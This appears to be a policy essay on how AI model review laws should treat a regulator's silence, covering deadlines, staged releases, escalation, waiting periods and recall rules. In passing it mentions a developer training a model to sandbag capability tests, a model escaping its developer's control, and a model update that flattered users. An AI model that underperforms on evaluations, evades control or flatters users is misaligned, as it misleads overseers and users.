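In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing three anonymous Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If their account is right, the delay was calculated inaction, as described in the earlier table. Neither case involved anyone deliberately letting the review period for a particular model expire, and there is no public record of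 anyone doing so.

The table lists what people could do if a frontier model needed review before release. These are inferences from the cases in other fields.

| Person | If silence lets the model out | If silence keeps it back |
|---|---|---|
| Official who wants it released | Leaves the file alone until the deadline | Has to get an approval signed |
| Official who wants it stopped | Requests another document, if that restarts the clock | Leaves the file alone |
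| Developer | Answers questions slowly, so that time runs out before the tests finish | Gains nothing by delay, unless an older model stays on sale meanwhile |
| President | Leaves posts empty, so that nobody can object | Leaves posts empty, so that nobody can approve |

Leaving posts empty would have the widest effect, because it would settle every case at once. Suppose Congress created a five-member AI commission that needed three votes to act, and the president filled only two seats. The commission could not approve or block any model, so the default in the law would determine whether all of them went on sale or none did. The president could blame the Senate for slow confirmations without naming a company. But an administration that wanted to hurt one developer and spare its rivals would do better with a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

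The Klamath arrangement is most likely to recur with models already in use. Suppose our developer has a two-year permit that stays valid while the regulator considers a renewal, and safety standards have become stricter since the first review. The developer would want to avoid the new tests. The regulator's staff may be glad to postpone a difficult decision, and requesting "updated documentation" every few months would let both sides delay. Like the Tribe, someone harmed by the model would be outside the arrangement and have no deadline to enforce. A developer waiting to release its first model would not agree to this, because it earns nothing until the regulator decides.

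A treaty on AI could copy the Iranian procedure. Suppose several countries agreed to let companies train models above a certain size, but worried that one government would veto any later attempt to stop them. The treaty could let any member report a serious danger, and the permission would end 30 days later unless the members voted to continue it. That would protect a cautious minority from being outvoted. But a country that was losing the AI race could also report a danger in bad faith to stop its rivals, and they might ignore the result, as Russia did.

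### The case for holding back

Deliberate inaction can be the responsible choice when the evidence will arrive after the deadline. Edwards explains that states reviewing a dam may need studies that take longer than the one year Congress allowed. A state can then certify the dam without the studies or lose its say in the decision. Refusing the request also delays the applicant, and letting it withdraw and refile avoids a formal refusal. An AI evaluator who needs three more weeks to test a suspected biological risk would face a similar choice on day 29.

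Delay is easier to defend when everyone with a stake can object to it. At the WTO meeting in November 2026, China and Türkiye asked members to postpone considering a ruling on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles because the two countries were still trying to settle the dispute. Members agreed to wait until December 17. Like the Klamath parties, both sides wanted the delay, but they asked for it in public and for a fixed period.

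A decision-maker may also hold back to avoid setting a bad precedent. The US Supreme Court refuses most cases, and a refusal sets no precedent. When it declined to review *Hoopa Valley*, the lower court's ruling stood, but the justices had not endorsed it for the whole country. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel called such restraint one of the court's "passive virtues" in 1961, since it let the justices avoid ruling on a divisive principle too early. The first regulator to judge a new kind of AI capability might have the same worry, because a hasty decision about one model could become the standard for all later ones.

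The United States makes a similar argument about the WTO's appeal judges, whose rulings influenced later cases. Its objection to particular rulings may well be sound, but for seven years leaving every seat empty has also prevented rulings it would have welcomed.

Legislators also have reason to refuse a compromise because whatever they agree to now becomes the status quo in later negotiations, as Buisseret and Bernhardt point out in *Dynamics of Policymaking*. In their model, a proposer sometimes does better by holding back, depending on who is likely to be in power later.

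This could apply to a federal AI law, as the earlier numbers show. Suppose safety rules are rated from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest), the deciding senator wants 5, and the present arrangement amounts to 2. Campaigners who want at least 8 can have a weak law now, at 4. If they accept it, the reversion point rises to 4, and the most they can get in a later Congress falls from 8 to 6.

Campaigners who refuse the weak law get 8 instead of 6 if they later control the agenda, and 2 instead of 4 if they don't. On average, refusing and accepting are equally good if they have a 50% chance of controlling the agenda. But refusing also means weaker rules in the meantime, so it makes sense only if they think their chances are clearly better than even. Campaigners who believe the greatest danger will come in the next few years should probably accept the weak law.

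Inaction can also protect a minority that would lose any vote. The Texas House of Representatives can do business only if two-thirds of its members are present. In August 2025 its Democrats left the state for two weeks to stop Republicans from redrawing the congressional map in their favour. The map passed soon after they returned, but the walkout had drawn national attention to it, and California's Democrats responded with a new map. The absence also delayed bills to help victims of that summer's floods.

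Neither the flood victims nor the Hoopa Valley Tribe had asked for the delay. The Tribe was also a minority, but it needed a decision to get relief. It spent nearly seven years seeking one while PacifiCorp kept running the dams.

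## What can a rule do besides proceed or halt?

If the law had let PacifiCorp withdraw and refile its request only once, the Klamath arrangement would have ended within two years. A limit like that keeps the default but changes the rules around it. Other rules give a late reviewer more time, allow part of the proposed action, pass the file to somebody else or make the action easier to undo. Most of them still need a final default in case nobody acts the second time either.

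### More time, once

Khan suggested replacing the automatic permission in OpenAI's blueprint with a time-limited extension, but did not specify how long it should last or what should happen when it expires.

A rule can also let the waiting period restart, as American merger review does. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait 30 days, after which they may complete the deal if the authorities have done nothing. If officials need longer, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which gives officials another 30 days. The buyer pays no new fee but can do this only once. Buyers often agree because officials could otherwise demand many documents and stop the deal until 30 days after the companies supply them.

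An extension works well when a surge in submissions is temporary. Suppose an office can complete ten reviews a month, and fifteen models arrive in March and five in April. With 30 extra days, it can finish all twenty by the end of April. But if fifteen arrive every month, the office can never review more than two-thirds of them, and the rest still run out of time, 30 days later. Officials may also start to treat day 60 as the real deadline, which would delay every developer by a month without any benefit to the public.

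### Part of the release

A rule can also treat silence as permission for limited use. On day 31, our developer could offer its model to a few customers, but a wider release would still need explicit approval.

OpenAI staged a release this way in 2019, without a regulator. It published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, holding back the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. When it finally published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The company was relying on a kind of silence, which was fairly weak evidence about the largest version because the smaller ones were less useful to anyone with bad intentions.

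A limited release makes sense if it reduces the possible harm by more than it reduces the benefit. In the running example, an overloaded reviewer's silence leaves a 4.3% chance that a model is dangerous, which is above the 2.4% threshold for a full release. If a release to twenty customers would do a twentieth of the harm and bring a quarter of the benefit, it would be worth allowing at any risk below about 11%. The developer could therefore go ahead with that release even though the reviewer had probably not looked at the model.

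The twentieth is the doubtful figure. Having fewer customers reduces the number of people who might misuse the model, but it protects much less against theft of the weights or a model that evades control inside the developer's own systems. A developer could also pick twenty customers who each build the model into an app with millions of users, so a rule would have to count users rather than customers, and perhaps limit what they can do with the model.

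### A signature or an explanation

A rule can also send the decision to a higher authority. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. If its members cannot agree by the end of their investigation, the case goes to the president, who has 15 days to decide. In December 2024 the committee deadlocked over Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel. President Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June with conditions.

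Escalation ended the deadlock, and everyone knew who had made the decision. But two presidents made opposite decisions on the same purchase within six months, which suggests that politics strongly influenced at least one of them. The companies had also restarted the review period in September 2024 with the committee's permission, which moved the decision past the November election.

Escalation also works only for a small number of cases. A commerce secretary with two late cases a year could read a briefing on each, but one with two a week would probably sign whatever the staff recommended.

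A milder rule requires the reviewer to explain publicly why it has not decided. Since 2018, federal energy commissioners have had to do this when a tie lets a filing take effect. Similarly, a 1990 law requires American courts to publish, twice a year, a list of the motions each judge has left undecided for more than six months. The legal scholars Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found that judges decide an unusually large number of motions just before each list. Judges evidently act to avoid embarrassment, though they may decide some motions too quickly, as the FDA may have done under deadlines.

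For frontier models, the explanation would be useful even if it embarrassed nobody. If CAISI had to say whether it was still testing, deadlocked, waiting for documents or short of staff, outsiders would have a much better idea of what its silence meant. CAISI could evade the requirement by writing "workload" in every case. Requiring it to give the date on which someone first tested the model would make that harder without revealing anything about the results.

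### A fixed wait

A waiting period protects the public for a set time even if no reviewer acts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company with a frontier model of "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer.

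If the agency does nothing, the wait appears simply to end, because Amodei's wording provides for a longer wait but not for an approval at the end of it. The proposal would therefore halt the company for a fixed time and then let it proceed by default. It also restricts only one use of the model, so the company could sell the model to the public from the first day.

A 60-to-90-day wait would slow AI only modestly, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that such a wait starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, though these are middle estimates from very wide ranges. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer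 wait. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training at least nine months before. One advantage it listed was that the public would probably get each model before the company used it for AI research, and so would have time to react.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites the gap between this and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

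The easiest way around a waiting period is to take small steps. Lifland's figures assume that the wait applies to every improvement, but Amodei's wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, so a company could avoid it by releasing six modest upgrades, each not significantly better than the last. A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of research ability, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this. An exemption for safety research would be even harder to police because, as the group notes, most research is likely to mix safety and capabilities.

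A rule based on dates is harder for officials to turn against a company they dislike than a rule based on judgment. The AI Futures Project makes this point about limits on computing power, which would apply equally to every frontier company. Amodei's version weakens that protection by letting an agency extend the wait. Congress could restore it by requiring any extension to apply to all companies.

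### Release with a way back

Under a recall rule, the developer releases the model on time, and the government can still reverse the release. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress would work roughly like this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of deaths, injuries or damage on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

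Those 72 hours start when the evaluators complete their assessment. If they never complete it, they have nothing to report, and the model stays on the market. A recall power therefore also needs a deadline for the evaluation. Without one, silence causes the same problem as it does in a review before release.

Officials also have to be willing to use the power. In the November essay, Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and even internal training, but through a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. For an official who is 60% sure that a popular model is dangerous, refusing to approve it would have been much easier than withdrawing it, which angers thousands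 of businesses at once.

If a recall comes too late, the developer can still be sued. Amodei writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). On that view, a reviewer's silence would give our developer permission to release but no defence in court if it had been careless. This seems right whatever the default is, because liability gives a developer a reason to recheck a model that it knows nobody else has checked. Mowshowitz agrees with keeping liability but doubts that liability alone could be enough.

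### Who should lose from silence?

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that at least one side would not have wanted. They called such a term a penalty default. To avoid it, that side has to raise the matter during negotiations, and so reveals what it knows.

The standard example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, which was to serve as the pattern for a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court would not make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller who stands to lose a lot now has to say so in advance to recover the loss, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. It is much easier for the miller to mention the idle mill than for the carrier to investigate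 every customer's business.

Karkkainen (2006) applied the idea to regulation in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. A harsh rule applies unless the company persuades the regulator to approve an alternative, which ideally should protect the environment at least as well. One of Karkkainen's examples is California's Proposition 65, which requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. If nobody has studied the exposure, the business has to put up the warning.

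The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in 2006 that contract law contains no real penalty defaults, though a legislature could still create one on purpose. Karkkainen reports a more practical objection, that powerful companies will game any system that lets them bargain with regulators.

In a model review, the party that can most easily supply what is missing changes partway through. At the start it is the developer, which has the model, the test results and the engineers who understand both. If a test is missing, the default should go against the developer, so that it has a reason to supply the results. Once the file is complete, only the reviewer can say whether anyone has read it, so the default should then go against the reviewer.

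Under either basic default, an official who leaves the file unread may lose nothing. If the model is released on day 31, the public bears the risk, and if it is held back, the developer bears the delay. In Hadley's case, by contrast, the miller who kept quiet bore the loss himself, and the theory depends on that. To put pressure on a late reviewer, a law needs a consequence that officials personally want to avoid, such as explaining themselves in public or sending the file to their boss. A financial penalty is riskier, because officials may rush their decisions to avoid it, as the FDA's bunched approvals suggest.

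Developers may also be able to speed up a slow review. Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the results. If a late review kept a model off the market, developers would have a strong reason to pay for enough evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again might still be lenient, so the government would do better to collect the fees and choose the evaluators itself.

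The theory fails when both sides want the silence to continue, as on the Klamath. Someone outside the arrangement then needs a way to end it. Karkkainen discusses "destabilization rights", a term the legal scholars Charles Sabel and William Simon use for legal means of breaking up an arrangement that isn't working. If people affected by a model could ask a court to set a deadline for deciding on its overdue renewal, neither the developer nor the regulator could delay the decision for a decade.

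### When companies lack evidence about their own models

Some AI companies have applied a kind of penalty default to themselves. Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 required the company to act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold unless its tests could show that the model was sufficiently below it.

A rule can also respond to missing evidence by allowing a release under tougher conditions, as happened with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had with earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including filters that check conversations for help with such weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

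In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met its threshold. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that the company can respond before a model reaches it.

These rules are fairly easy for companies to follow as long as the stricter safeguards exist. If nobody has yet invented adequate safeguards for the next level of danger, treating a model as though it had reached that level means not releasing it. A company under commercial pressure may then prefer to change the rule. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to hold back models unless adequate safeguards were in place. It put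 more weight on publishing regular reports about the risks.

A less obvious drawback is that once a company has switched on the stricter safeguards, it has little reason to pay for an expensive trial to find out whether they were necessary. Opus 4's users had better protection, but the rule did not require anyone to settle whether the model was dangerous.

As reported by The Straits Times, Anthropic's latest commitment lets training start unless somebody decides to wait. The newspaper says the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. By contrast, under the 2025 policy, somebody had to show that a model was safe enough before the company could use the ordinary safeguards. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two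 or three days, but Amodei says it has already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The commitment would be firmer if training could start only after a named executive, or the outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to work with, had confirmed in writing that the progress was good enough.

### Day 31 for three kinds of release

Suppose our developer reaches day 31 without an answer in three different cases. The designs below combine the rules above, and their numbers are illustrative.

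A developer wants to release a minor update to improve a closed model that the reviewer has already examined. If the reviewer hasn't objected, the update goes out on day 31, provided the developer keeps the old version ready to restore. The reviewer must then act if it wants the update withdrawn.

This suits closed models because developers can reverse an update quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users complained that it had started to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the old version within days. The update's test results had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A government reviewer with 30 days might well have missed the problem too.

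The developer could game the rule by presenting a major upgrade as a series of minor ones. Suppose the law requires a full review if a model scores 25% higher on the regulator's tests. A developer that raises the score by 10% with each update never triggers a full review if the law compares each version with the previous one. If the law instead compares it with the last version the reviewer examined, the third update triggers a full review because the score is by then 33% higher. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar safeguard, which required new tests after six months of accumulated improvements.

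**A new frontier model.** Here the model is closed but much more capable than anything the reviewer has seen. The procedure could run as follows:

1. By day 10, the reviewer lists everything missing from the file. The clock stops until the developer supplies it, and later requests do not stop the clock.
2. On day 31, if there is no decision, the developer may offer the model to a limited number of users through its own servers. The reviewer gets 30 more days and publishes its reasons for being late.
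3. On day 61, the file goes to the commerce secretary, who has 15 days to approve or refuse a wider release in writing.
4. If the secretary does neither, the limited release continues, the wider release waits, and the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

The reviewer must therefore act next on day 31, the secretary on day 61 and, if necessary, a judge from day 76. In the earlier example, waiting cost the developer $20 million a week. If the limited release earns a quarter of that, the developer still loses nearly $100 million between day 31 and day 76. That is a large loss to bear because of somebody else's backlog, and some would say the developer should be free to release after day 61.

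Each party could exploit a different step. A reviewer who wants more time could ask on day 10 for a test that takes months. The developer could bury a worrying result in thousands of pages delivered on day 29, unless the law restarted the clock for important new information. A secretary who disliked the company could leave its model in the limited stage and say nothing, while approving its competitors' models within a week. The court order is meant to prevent this, but a judge would probably order the secretary only to make a decision, and the secretary could then refuse approval.

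A developer cannot recall a model's weights after an open-weight release. It would also struggle to learn what went wrong, because, as Khan points out, it cannot observe incidents on other people's computers. On day 31, therefore, the weights stay private, but the developer may offer the model to a limited number of users through its own servers, which produces some evidence about how people use it. The reviewer must act next. After day 61 that responsibility passes to the secretary, who must sign before anyone publishes the weights.

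Sharing the weights with a few trusted researchers should not count as a limited release. Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A developer that disliked the rule could share its weights widely enough to make a leak likely and then call the leak an accident. It could also have a foreign subsidiary publish them.

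Officials could abuse this rule more easily than the other two, because they could block open models indefinitely without issuing a ban. Developers of closed models might quietly encourage them to do so, since it would remove free competitors. The law could reduce the problem by giving the secretary a firm deadline and requiring written reasons for a refusal. It could also exempt models no more capable than ones whose weights are already public, since holding those back would prevent little.
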